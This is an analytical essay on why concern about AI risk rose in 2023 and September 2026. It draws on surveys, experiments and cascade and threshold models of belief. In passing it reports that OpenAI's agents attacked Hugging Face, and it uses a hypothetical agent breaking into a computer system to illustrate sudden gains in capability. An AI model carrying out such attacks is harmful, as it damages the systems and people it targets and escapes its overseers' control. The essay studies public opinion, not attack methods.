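As a group, though, experts are less worried than the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated a random 15. The experts thought the scenarios more likely to happen than the public did, but also less risky and more beneficial. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged a scenario overall.

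The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual review, shows a similar gap in expectations in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The public's forecasts of AI capabilities matched the experts' only 9% of the time, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. If expecting capable AI soon were enough to make people worry, the experts should have been more worried than the public. Similarly, researchers in Grace's surveys brought their date for human-level AI forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 without raising their estimates of the danger.

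The comparison is not entirely fair, because people who think AI is harmful are less likely to choose a career in it. Such surveys are also mostly about AI in hospitals and offices, and experts may be calmer about these uses without being calmer about losing control of AI.

Results for the general public are mixed. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, excitement was more common in many countries among people who had heard a lot about AI. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Brauner and colleagues cite two studies in which familiarity with AI or computing was associated with more trust, and one in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk.

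Young Americans are the best evidence for the prediction. They use chatbots more than older people do, and the share of them who are mainly concerned has risen by 13 points since 2023, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen. But they are also looking for their first jobs, so they might have become just as worried by reading about layoffs.

### The same models in different countries

The largest recent comparison is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025. In the median country of the 25 surveyed, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was about 50% in the United States and Italy, and nearly as high in Australia, Brazil and Greece. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that it was only 19% in India and 16% in South Korea.

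South Korea is the hardest case for the capability explanation. It is rich and thoroughly online, and its people can use the same chatbots as Americans, yet Americans are three times as likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Differences within a country can be even larger. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. The figure was 20% among Greeks who were online almost constantly and 52% among those online less often.

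People in countries with heavier AI use are not more worried about it either. Stanford HAI describes a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work. In most of Europe and North America, about half did, and they trusted it less. The survey probably exaggerates the gap in use, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach educated people in cities, and other data show that a larger share of the population uses AI in richer countries.

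People's expectations of how AI will affect them seem to matter more. Gains in capability are more worrying to people who expect AI to take their jobs and doubt that anyone will stop it. In surveys by the polling company Ipsos, more than 60% of people in South Korea, India, Japan, Mexico and Nigeria expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, while 67% of Americans expected it to eliminate jobs. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% of people in Singapore.

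Capability could still explain why concern changed, even if it can't explain why some countries started out more worried than others. Ipsos also asks people whether products and services that use AI make them nervous, and Stanford HAI gives the international average for each year:

| Year | Nervous about AI products and services |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 39% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 50% |
| 2025 | 52% |

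This is almost the same pattern as in Pew's American polls, with one jump of 13 points and then very little change. The list of countries changed over the years, which may explain part of the jump. But similar jumps in two such different surveys suggest a cause that reached many countries in 2023, such as ChatGPT or news of the pause letter.

Local causes can affect concern as much as gains in capability do. Nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, while the world average rose by two, even though Indians had the same models as everyone else.

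### Experiments on exposure to AI

Polls can't separate the effect of a new system from the effect of everything else that happened in the same months, but in principle experiments can, because researchers choose what each participant is told.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the second step of the capability explanation almost directly. In their experiment, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises, 2,440 American adults read randomly chosen forecasts of when AI would transform the economy, with dates from 2026 to 2060. People who read the earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They hardly changed their minds about when jobs would disappear or what the government should do.

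If concern depended mainly on how near people thought advanced AI was, a difference of 34 years between the forecasts should have had a larger effect. But the forecasts hardly changed when people themselves expected job losses, so many readers probably didn't believe them. This is consistent with the idea that people have to see a capable machine for themselves.

Reading about AI's dangers can raise concern somewhat, even when AI has become no more capable. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that researchers showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of these dangers, and those who read about future catastrophes became more concerned about them. Participants remained more worried about present harms, such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs, than about threats to humanity.

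Actually using AI may make people calmer. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year and questioned them three times. They reported depending on AI more as time went on, but their feelings about it faded:

| Attitude to AI | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |
| Positive | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |

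Negative attitudes rose slightly at first and then fell. Overall they fell by half a standard deviation of the individual changes, a moderate effect, and positive attitudes fell somewhat less. The sample was small and had no comparison group of people who avoided AI, so something else might have caused the change. Still, it would help explain why Pew's polls stayed flat. By February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots, far more than in 2024 (Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026)), and people may get used to capable AI about as fast as companies improve it.

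The best test would be to give randomly chosen people a much more capable system and ask them some months later whether they fear losing control of AI. None of these studies did this, though it would not be very expensive.

### Level, demonstrations and incidents

Gains in capability could have raised concern in three ways. People may respond to the level of capability itself, to demonstrations they can see, or to incidents in which a capable system does harm. Demonstrations best fit the jump in concern in 2023, and incidents best fit the change in the industry's position in 2026. The level of capability fits neither very well.

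| Change in concern | Level | Demonstrations | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers speak up, 2015 | Hard to test, since the index begins in December 2021 | Partial fit: researchers had seen deep learning succeed since 2012, but the famous Go victory came a year later | Poor fit: no major incident |
| Public and leading researchers, 2023 | Poor fit: a modest rise in the best score | Good fit: ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Poor fit: no major incident |
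| Little change among the public, 2023 to mid-2026 | Poor fit: the largest rise in the best score | Fairly good fit: most gains were hard to see | Fairly good fit: the most serious cases came later |
| Surge of September 2026 | Unclear: no new public record, but progress inside companies | Partial fit: the Navier–Stokes proof, announced the same day | Good fit for the industry, weaker for the public |

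The release of ChatGPT was close to a natural experiment in separating the level of AI capability from its public demonstration. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used a model from the same series. Most of the capability therefore already existed, but few people outside the field had noticed it. In November, OpenAI added a free chat window that anyone could use.

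Even so, concern had barely changed since 2021 when Pew surveyed people two weeks after ChatGPT's release. People may have needed a few months to try it or hear about it, or GPT-4 and the public warnings of the following spring may have had more effect than ChatGPT. No poll was repeated often enough to show which explanation is right.

To raise concern, a demonstration also has to mean something to the person watching. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025. Concern rose by two percentage points between the Pew polls before and after that result, which could be chance. Bengio would have understood at once what the result implied, but most people have never tried an olympiad problem and may not realize how hard they are.

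Incidents clearly affected people who understood them. The attack on Hugging Face came shortly before the employees' letter, and Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The public seems to have reacted less, since opinions of AI's effect on society in Reuters/Ipsos polling changed little even after Coxon's warning.

### How smooth progress could cause a sudden jump

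Gains in capability could still explain the sudden jump in concern even though the index rose steadily, because steady progress can produce abrupt changes in what a machine can do. Epoch AI finds that a model's expected score on any one test follows an S-shaped curve as its index score rises. On some tests the curve is so steep that a few extra index points can take models from getting most of the questions wrong to getting most of them right.

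Long tasks have the same property. Suppose that breaking into a computer system takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 200 attempts. At 95% it will succeed about once in 13, and at 99% about three times in five. Someone who had watched the agent fail for years could reasonably become alarmed quite suddenly, even though it had improved only a little each month.

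Beliefs may work in a similar way. Each person may have some level of capability at which the danger stops sounding like science fiction. If many people share roughly the same level, concern will jump when AI reaches it, and then stop rising because those people are already concerned. (A person's threshold may also depend on how many others are worried, which would make the jump partly social.)

This defence can explain Pew's figures only if people's thresholds were oddly distributed. About 38% of Americans must have been mainly concerned before AI reached 119 on the index, and another 14% must have had thresholds between 119 and 126. Almost nobody can have had a threshold between 126 and 162, unless some people became less concerned as others crossed theirs. The remaining 48% must have thresholds above 162 or would never become mainly concerned.

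That gap is easier to believe if people's thresholds are particular events instead of points on a scale. Almost anyone can recognise a fluent conversation, and the general public could first have one with an AI in late 2022. The next such event might be a robot that can do housework, or an employer replacing a whole office with AI. The defence would be much stronger if its supporters named these events before they happened, because almost any jump in concern can be matched afterwards with something AI had recently become able to do.

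## Do social dynamics explain the rise in concern?

A person may start to worry when AI reaches a certain level, or when enough other people are worrying. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied the second kind of threshold and showed that a very small change in a crowd's members can completely change how the crowd behaves.

His main example is a riot in a crowd of 100 people. One of them will riot even if nobody else does, so his threshold is 0. Another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to someone who will join only once 99 are. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join him, and the riot would end with one rioter.

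The two crowds differ only in that one person is slightly more cautious, but newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a "demented troublemaker" watched by solid citizens in the second.

The same thing can happen with more realistic thresholds. F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r has already joined, F(r) will have joined at the next step, and the process stops when F(r) equals r. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, about four people end up joining. With a standard deviation of 13, almost everyone does. The average threshold is the same, but the wider spread means a few more people are willing to join early.

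A big reaction therefore doesn't need a big cause. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million views, and Jacob Coxon's in September got 150 times as many. A small difference between the two audiences might have been enough to produce that gap. But the audiences may have differed a lot, because between the two resignations OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and many Americans had turned against data centres. Nobody has measured people's thresholds for speaking up about AI, so the model can explain any jump in concern, or the lack of one, after the fact.

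### How a belief spreads

The people in Granovetter's square decide what to do, and they need not change their minds. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) extended the idea to beliefs about danger and described two processes that usually occur together. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt the belief that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think is the accepted view, whatever they privately believe, to win approval or avoid criticism.

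Each process strengthens the other because listeners can't easily tell who is sincere. The availability heuristic also strengthens both. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so when a striking event starts people talking, the talk makes the danger easier to imagine and makes it seem more likely.

Kuran and Sunstein point out that joining an informational cascade can be rational. Suppose 100 people take turns saying whether some technology is dangerous. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and each hears what everyone before her said. If the first two agree, the third person and everyone after her should go along with them, even if their own clues point the other way, because two clues outweigh one. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the next pair starts afresh.

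A crowd like this soon becomes unanimous, and it is right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for one person. If all 100 had voted in secret, the majority would almost always have been right. Once the cascade starts, later speakers add no information, so the agreement of 90 people may rest on two clues.

Cascades can therefore spread true or false beliefs. Kuran and Sunstein's examples of costly errors include the reaction to TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded in 1996. Many people suspected terrorists, but investigators traced the explosion to a fuel tank. Their wider list of cascades includes the campaign against smoking, and smoking does kill people. If fear of AI spread by cascade, the number of frightened people is weak evidence of danger, but they could still be right.

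### Public statements and private answers

If people had been hiding their worries to protect their reputations, a cascade should change what they say in public more than what they say anonymously. AI researchers fit this prediction well. In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction, while the median researcher's anonymous estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Some of those who spoke up had probably kept their worries quiet for years, in a field that McDermott described in 1976 as always close to "crackpottery".

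September 2026 looks similar. Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him, and politicians soon followed. But the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose by only three percentage points.

The public's change in 2023 is harder to explain as a reputational cascade. Pew's figure rose by 14 points, and few people have much reason to fake their answers to a pollster. An informational cascade could have caused the rise, since most Americans knew little about AI and were hearing alarming things from people who seemed to know more. But Americans were also trying ChatGPT for the first time, which could have raised their concern directly. Both explanations predict a jump in the same months, so the polls cannot distinguish between them.

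### The fire alarm debate

Social pressure can also keep people calm when they ought to worry. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that fear of looking foolish stops people from acting on the danger of AI, and that no event would remove that fear in time.

He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student in a group had been as likely to respond as a student alone, at least one would have responded about 98% of the time.

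Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, but it solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving.

He thought that AI would produce many warning signs but no clear alarm, because people could always argue about what a new achievement meant. Experts tend to judge how far off a technology is by how hard the work feels, which is a poor guide. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. The first impressive tasks that machines master also tend to need less intelligence than people had supposed, as chess did.

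At one conference, a panel of famous researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively replied. One suggested a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other suggested a program scoring 80% on Winograd's puzzles about pronouns, where the best score was then between 50% and 60%. Within months a program had reached about 70%.

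Grace (2021) replied that even fire alarms don't work this way. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment with an added alarm, a participant surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. She guesses that alarms mostly help by alerting people who haven't noticed a fire, such as those who are asleep. She thinks pressure from people in authority and the unbearable noise also help to get people out.

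Grace accepted that embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but she thought concern could still build gradually, as a few people risk looking foolish and make it easier for the next few. She pointed to the ozone layer and genetic engineering, where scientists became worried and acted without a single decisive moment. She also suggested that Stephen Hawking's warning about AI was more like a fire alarm than a program's victory at Go was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgement. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the forum version of her essay, thought she had missed the point, and argued that if alarms hardly ever exist, that is bad news, because people have to make an effort to create them.

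Yudkowsky has so far been right that no technical achievement would settle the argument. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that people had proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as signs that human-level AI was imminent, and that most people did not draw that conclusion when machines managed all three. ChatGPT alarmed Bengio but not LeCun. The Navier–Stokes proof did not convince Cal Newport that agents built on language models would become superintelligent.

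He was less accurate about embarrassment. He expected that, until the very end, people would never be able to tell from those around them that they could call human-level AI imminent without looking foolish. By June 2023, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several AI companies had all publicly treated extinction as a serious risk, which made it less embarrassing to share that concern. These were social events rather than technical ones, consistent with Grace's remark about Hawking. But her picture of gradually growing concern fits researchers better than the public. The share of researchers who wanted safety to get more priority rose by about 20 percentage points before ChatGPT came out, whereas public concern jumped once and then stayed flat.

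No leading AI company paused in 2023, and in September 2026 the chief executives who favoured slowing down wanted their competitors to slow down too. A public warning removes the embarrassment of stopping, but a company that stops first still loses business to the others.

### Trusted insiders and political parties

Most people cannot judge whether AI might escape control, so they may rely on someone they trust. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology know best. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

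Trusting insiders is reasonable up to a point, since they see systems that nobody else has seen. But Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton have heard many of the same arguments, so they are not three independent witnesses. An insider's warning also doesn't always cause alarm. Far fewer people noticed when Sharma and Jan Leike, who were also insiders, resigned.

Cues from political parties don't seem to explain the jump in concern in 2023. If voters had learned to fear AI from their party's leaders, Democrats and Republicans should have differed at the time, but that summer they were almost equally likely to tell YouGov that AI could someday threaten the human race. As late as 2025, Pew found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. A gap between the parties has since appeared in Pew's polls, but it came too late to explain the 2023 jump. The first reaction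 to Coxon wasn't partisan either, since Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both took up his warning.

### The companies' interest in seeming dangerous

Ball mainly argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He thinks technology leaders have cultivated a myth of their own genius, and that calling their products dangerous is a way of boasting about them. Others made similar complaints in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and a *Washington Post* article in which critics said such claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

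There is some evidence for a commercial motive. The heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues give that figure but found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. (One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they are not neutral.)

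The strong version of this theory doesn't easily explain why people warned of extinction at their own expense. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, and Hinton gave up his job at Google. The warnings also prompted senators to propose bans, which is not what a sales pitch is meant to do. The theory also fails to explain the timing, because AI companies wanted investors just as much in 2024 and 2025, when public concern was flat.

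It is more plausible that companies profit from the fear of AI than that they invented it. They could, for example, support rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. But the danger might be real even if companies profit from the fear.

Critics add that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, which would suit the companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in these experiments stayed more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

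Some participants read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like The New York Times. The table shows how the headlines about AI as a threat to humanity changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

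| Rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, only the first effect was clear in both experiments. The drop of 0.42, the only result that supported the distraction theory, disappeared in the larger experiment.

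The change was only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but participants saw just five headlines, which is little compared with the coverage in September 2026. The experiments provide less evidence about cascades, because the researchers did not vary what participants knew about other people's opinions. They also do not show how long the effect lasts.

### An organised campaign

Some commentators think that activists planned the whole surge in concern. Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, a column on the conservative website PJ Media, asked how one unknown man's warning could be everywhere at once. She quoted the physicist Andrew Côté, who called nearly every recent moral panic "a politically funded operation". She also grouped the alarm about AI with the alarm about climate change and Covid. The Covid example weakens her argument, because Covid killed millions of people, which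 shows that sudden, widespread alarm can be about something real.

Coxon arranged a story in The Wall Street Journal before he posted, as people with something to announce often do, and donors had paid for years of work on AI risk. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They can work in charities, companies, newspapers or governments, and may be selfish, altruistic or both. In this sense there was certainly a campaign, but the same is true of most causes, good and bad.

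It is harder to explain why this attempt succeeded when so many others had failed. In November 2025, ten months before Coxon resigned, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that campaigns about existential risk had "not produced sustained mobilization". They blamed people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty imagining exponential growth, and the lack of connection to their own lives. They found that people became more concerned when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. If campaigners could produce a surge whenever they liked, they would have done so earlier. They had already tried open letters, a call to ban superintelligence, and a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

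The campaign explanation accounts better for why a warning was ready when people wanted one. Campaigners had already written the arguments, drafted the policies and found people willing to appear on television.

### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 what often happens to public alarm. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, experts and campaigners know about a problem, but most people pay no attention.
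2. In the stage of alarmed discovery, a crisis brings the problem to everyone's notice, and people are eager to fix it.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost.
4. Their interest gradually declines.
5. The issue enters a post-problem stage, which Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (quoted by Cahn).

Fear of extinction followed this path at first, falling in YouGov's polls until late 2024, but then mostly recovered. General concern in Pew's polls fell by only two points between 2023 and 2025. However, Downs wrote about attention rather than concern, and people can stop thinking about a problem without deciding that it has gone away.

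The surge of September 2026 is too recent to judge. If Downs was right, support for slowing AI should weaken when people see what they would have to sacrifice. Most Americans supported a slowdown in September, but nobody had yet asked them to give anything up.

A brief period of attention can still have lasting effects. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* tested Downs's idea on US government activity and found that this activity peaks during or just after the height of public concern. An agency created then can keep working after voters lose interest.

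### Forgotten warnings

Downs's first two stages make a long period of warning followed by sudden concern sound normal. But people usually construct such histories by starting with a danger the public now fears and looking for earlier warnings. They nearly always find some, because somebody has warned about almost everything. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings and only ten eventually cause public alarm. Someone who studies only those ten will wrongly conclude that ignored warnings always cause alarm eventually.

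Warnings about AI do go back decades, and public concern did jump in 2023, as Pew found by asking the same question before and after. It is less clear that the public was indifferent until then. Pollsters seldom asked about AI, and in 1987 about four in ten Americans already expected it to do mostly harm.

Other hazards have followed different paths. The four below are only examples, but they include two where the worst fears did not come true.

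| Hazard | Early warning | When concern rose | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1965, from scientists advising President Johnson | 1988 | The planet kept warming |
| Damage to the ozone layer | 1974, from two chemists | By 1976 | Governments restricted the chemicals, and scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985 |
| Genetic engineering of bacteria | Early 1970s, from biologists | 1974 to 1977 | The feared epidemics did not happen, and officials relaxed the rules |
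| Self-replicating nanotechnology | 1986, from the engineer Eric Drexler | 2000 to 2004, mostly among campaigners and commentators | Nobody built the machines, and concern faded |

Climate change is the closest match to the story people tell about AI. In June 1988, during a heat wave and a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a natural variation. The story was soon on front pages, and governments set up an international panel on climate change that year. Americans came to hold a true belief partly because of a hot summer that everyone could feel, though one summer in one country is poor evidence about the world's climate.

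Americans then became less worried about global warming as the evidence for it got stronger. Gallup found that 35% worried a great deal about it in 1989 and only 24% in 1997. Concern later recovered, and Democrats and Republicans moved far apart on the issue. Both the rise and the fall in concern were poor guides to the danger, so the flat polls on AI since 2023 are not very reassuring.

Concern about nanotechnology, by contrast, faded. Drexler had imagined tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume all living things, a disaster that became known as grey goo. Bill Joy brought the idea to a large audience in 2000. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines could not work. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone could build them in the foreseeable future. Drexler himself argued that year that useful nanotechnology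 did not require machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

The comparison with AI is useful because Joy warned about intelligent robots and nanotechnology in the same article. Both warnings had a vivid story and a respected insider behind them. Over the next twenty-five years engineers built increasingly capable AI but no self-replicating nanomachines, and only the fear of AI grew. This suggests that a frightening story needs some visible progress to last, even if a cascade determines when it spreads. But one pair of cases can't prove this, and AI safety also attracted far richer donors.
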